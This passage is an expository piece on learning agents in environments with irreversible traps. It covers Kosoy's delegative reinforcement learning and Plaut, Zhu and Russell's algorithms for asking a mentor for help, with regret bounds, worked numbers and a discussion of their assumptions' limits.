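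The condition of Leike and colleagues is usually more demanding, because the loss from recovery must vanish relative to the agent's horizon, which grows more slowly than the agent's age. For an agent that is a million steps old, a way back of 5,000 steps is only 0.5% of its age, but with the weights e^(−√t)/√t the agent would lose 92% of the value. If the length of the way back grew like t^0.6, the environment could still be value-stable, but it would not be recoverable under these weights.

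Ryabko and Hutter also consider environments with traps. If such an environment satisfies a suitable version of value-stability, an agent can achieve the average reward that is still attainable after the worst history. In the two-door example, that average is zero, so the guarantee is trivial.

### An advisor who avoids traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* still allows traps but adds an advisor. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor chooses the action, and the agent sees both the action and the next state. The agent knows the reward of each state and has a list of N hypotheses, each describing a finite MDP and how the advisor would behave in it.

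In every state, the advisor must never take an action that reduces the value attainable in the long run, and it must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some p > 0. An advisor can meet both conditions without being good at the task. In a bandit with ten arms, an advisor that picks arms uniformly at random meets them for any p below 0.1, because no pull does lasting harm and each arm is chosen with probability 0.1. Always delegating to this advisor would give linear regret, so the agent has to learn to do better.

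Kosoy's algorithm combines posterior sampling with a safety check:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and plans to follow an optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise, it delegates.
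4. It updates its beliefs after each step and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

The number of delegations is limited because each one is informative. When the agent delegates, hypotheses with a total probability of at least η disagree with the others about what the advisor might do. The agent therefore gains information of at least order ηp, on average, from seeing the advisor's choice. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηp).

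With A actions, and with η and the interval length chosen to suit γ, the regret as a share of the maximum value is at most of order

[N⁶ · ln N · (1/p + A) · (τ + 1) · (1−γ)]^(1/4),

where τ is roughly the number of steps' reward that a repairable mistake can cost. The number of delegations grows only like (1−γ)^(−1/4), so the agent asks for help on a vanishing share of the steps in its horizon.

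With N = 10, A = 10, p = 0.1, τ = 9 and the unspecified constant set to 1, a loss of 0.01 needs an effective horizon of about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ steps, or some 1,500 years at one microsecond per step. With a probability of about 98%, the agent delegates at most 820 million times, or once every 56 million steps on average. Doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies the horizon by more than 64.

These figures overstate the difficulty of easy cases. With two doors and an advisor that always opens the good one, the agent learns which door is good by delegating once, but the formula still gives a horizon of about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ steps if p = 0.5. Part of the excess comes from the proof, which first bounds the average regret over all N hypotheses and then multiplies by N to cover the worst hypothesis.

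Without delegation, the two doors would rule out any such bound even for N = 2.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A finite list of hypotheses and states is a strong restriction, since an agent in the real world may never see exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list with a notion of similarity. At each step the agent sees a situation x, described by n numbers, and either acts or asks a mentor with a fixed policy. Each action a has an unknown probability μ(x, a) of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities, and its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The agent never observes μ and learns only from the mentor's answers.

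Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization": what the mentor would do in a situation x′ is nearly as safe in a similar situation x. Formally, with m(x) for the mentor's action in x,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the worst-case regret goes to 1. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

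The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent can't use an answer from one section in another. The wrong action is only slightly dangerous, because the safe action changes from section to section and similar situations must carry similar risks. For example, take L = 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests. The agent makes no request in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrongly in about half of them. Each wrong step has a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 such steps, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

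The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, it is enough for the class to have a finite VC dimension and for situations not to concentrate too heavily in any small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. The impossibility proof violates this condition because it uses an unlimited number of sections.

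Plaut and colleagues give a general version of the algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent trains an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action, using the mentor's answers to requests made at random times. Before following a prediction, the agent considers the earlier situations in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar. Among those where the mentor took the predicted action, it finds the one most similar to the current situation. If the two are too different, it asks for help again.

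The random requests keep the number of wrong predictions low, and the similarity check limits the harm of each. With n = 1 and T = 10⁸, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about a million random requests and 100 mistakes. It follows a prediction only if a similar earlier case lies within a distance of 0.0001, so each mistake adds a risk of at most about 0.0001, for a total of about 0.01. In general, both the added risk and the share of steps with a request are of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). The risk falls as T grows because the agent sets its threshold according to T, so in a longer run it makes more requests in total and accepts less risk per step.

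The table shows the length of run at which each quantity reaches 1%, again without constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation | Added risk, 2024 algorithm | Share of steps with a request, 2024 algorithm | Both, 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10¹² |
| 10 | 10⁴² | 10⁸⁴ | 10⁴⁴ |

The later algorithm reduces risk slightly more slowly but needs far fewer requests for help. With ten numbers, neither algorithm becomes self-sufficient in any realistic time.

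Avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee a high reward, and the 2024 paper left open whether an agent could have both sublinear regret and sublinear requests in an MDP with traps and no restarts. The 2025 paper proves that it can, even with infinitely many states. Regret now means the mentor's total reward minus the agent's, starting from the same state. The algorithm is unchanged and never observes μ, so its safety guarantee holds simultaneously for every μ that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore use μ to represent transition probabilities and limit how much the agent's states can differ from the mentor's. The regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the last column of the table also applies to an average loss of 0.01.

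Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 bound by Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko has the same exponent as theirs. That result covers infinite-state MDPs in which the agent can recover from every mistake, and it needs no mentor. At least for these two bounds, irreversibility doesn't worsen the rate, but the agent has to ask for help.

### What the assumptions leave unsolved

One can object that both approaches avoid the problem of traps by assumption, since the first assumes there are none and the second assumes the agent can ask someone who knows where they are. An agent also cannot verify from experience that its environment is recoverable. As long as it has never entered a trap, its history is consistent both with an environment that has no traps and with one where the next untried action leads to a trap.

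Part of the reply is that every guarantee has to assume something that rules out the two-door example. Kosoy adds that prior knowledge is not a strong assumption for tasks that people can already do, because people have the knowledge and the problem is to transfer it. An advisor can transfer it even when it is too intuitive to write down. Plaut and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who supervises AI doctors and a driver who can take over from an automated vehicle. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no mentor is safe enough.

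This reply supports the mentor better than it supports recoverability. People can arrange for a mentor, whereas they can make an environment recoverable only where they control it, for instance by keeping backups. But the mentor must also be safe in the unusual situations that the agent brings about, and even a small failure rate accumulates over time. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of fatal failure at each step has less than a 1% chance of surviving five million steps. An agent that matches this mentor is just as unlikely to survive, even though it has almost no regret.

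The result also depends heavily on the similarity assumption. The agent doesn't need to know L or the numbers that describe a situation, but it must be able to tell when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray. These normally carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure of similarity would have to place them far apart. An agent with a poor measure would treat the second spot as familiar and not ask for help.

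Neither approach helps with a danger that nobody understands yet. Suppose the mentor has never pulled the lever that leads either to a higher reward or to none forever. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so their agent has no regret if it leaves the lever alone. Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor, but only by choosing more consistently among actions that the advisor sometimes takes. If pulling the lever is optimal and the advisor never does so, the advisor violates the second condition and the bound does not apply. An agent can therefore learn from a mentor what is safe without repeating earlier mistakes, but someone must first have gained that knowledge, by taking the risk or by finding a safe test.
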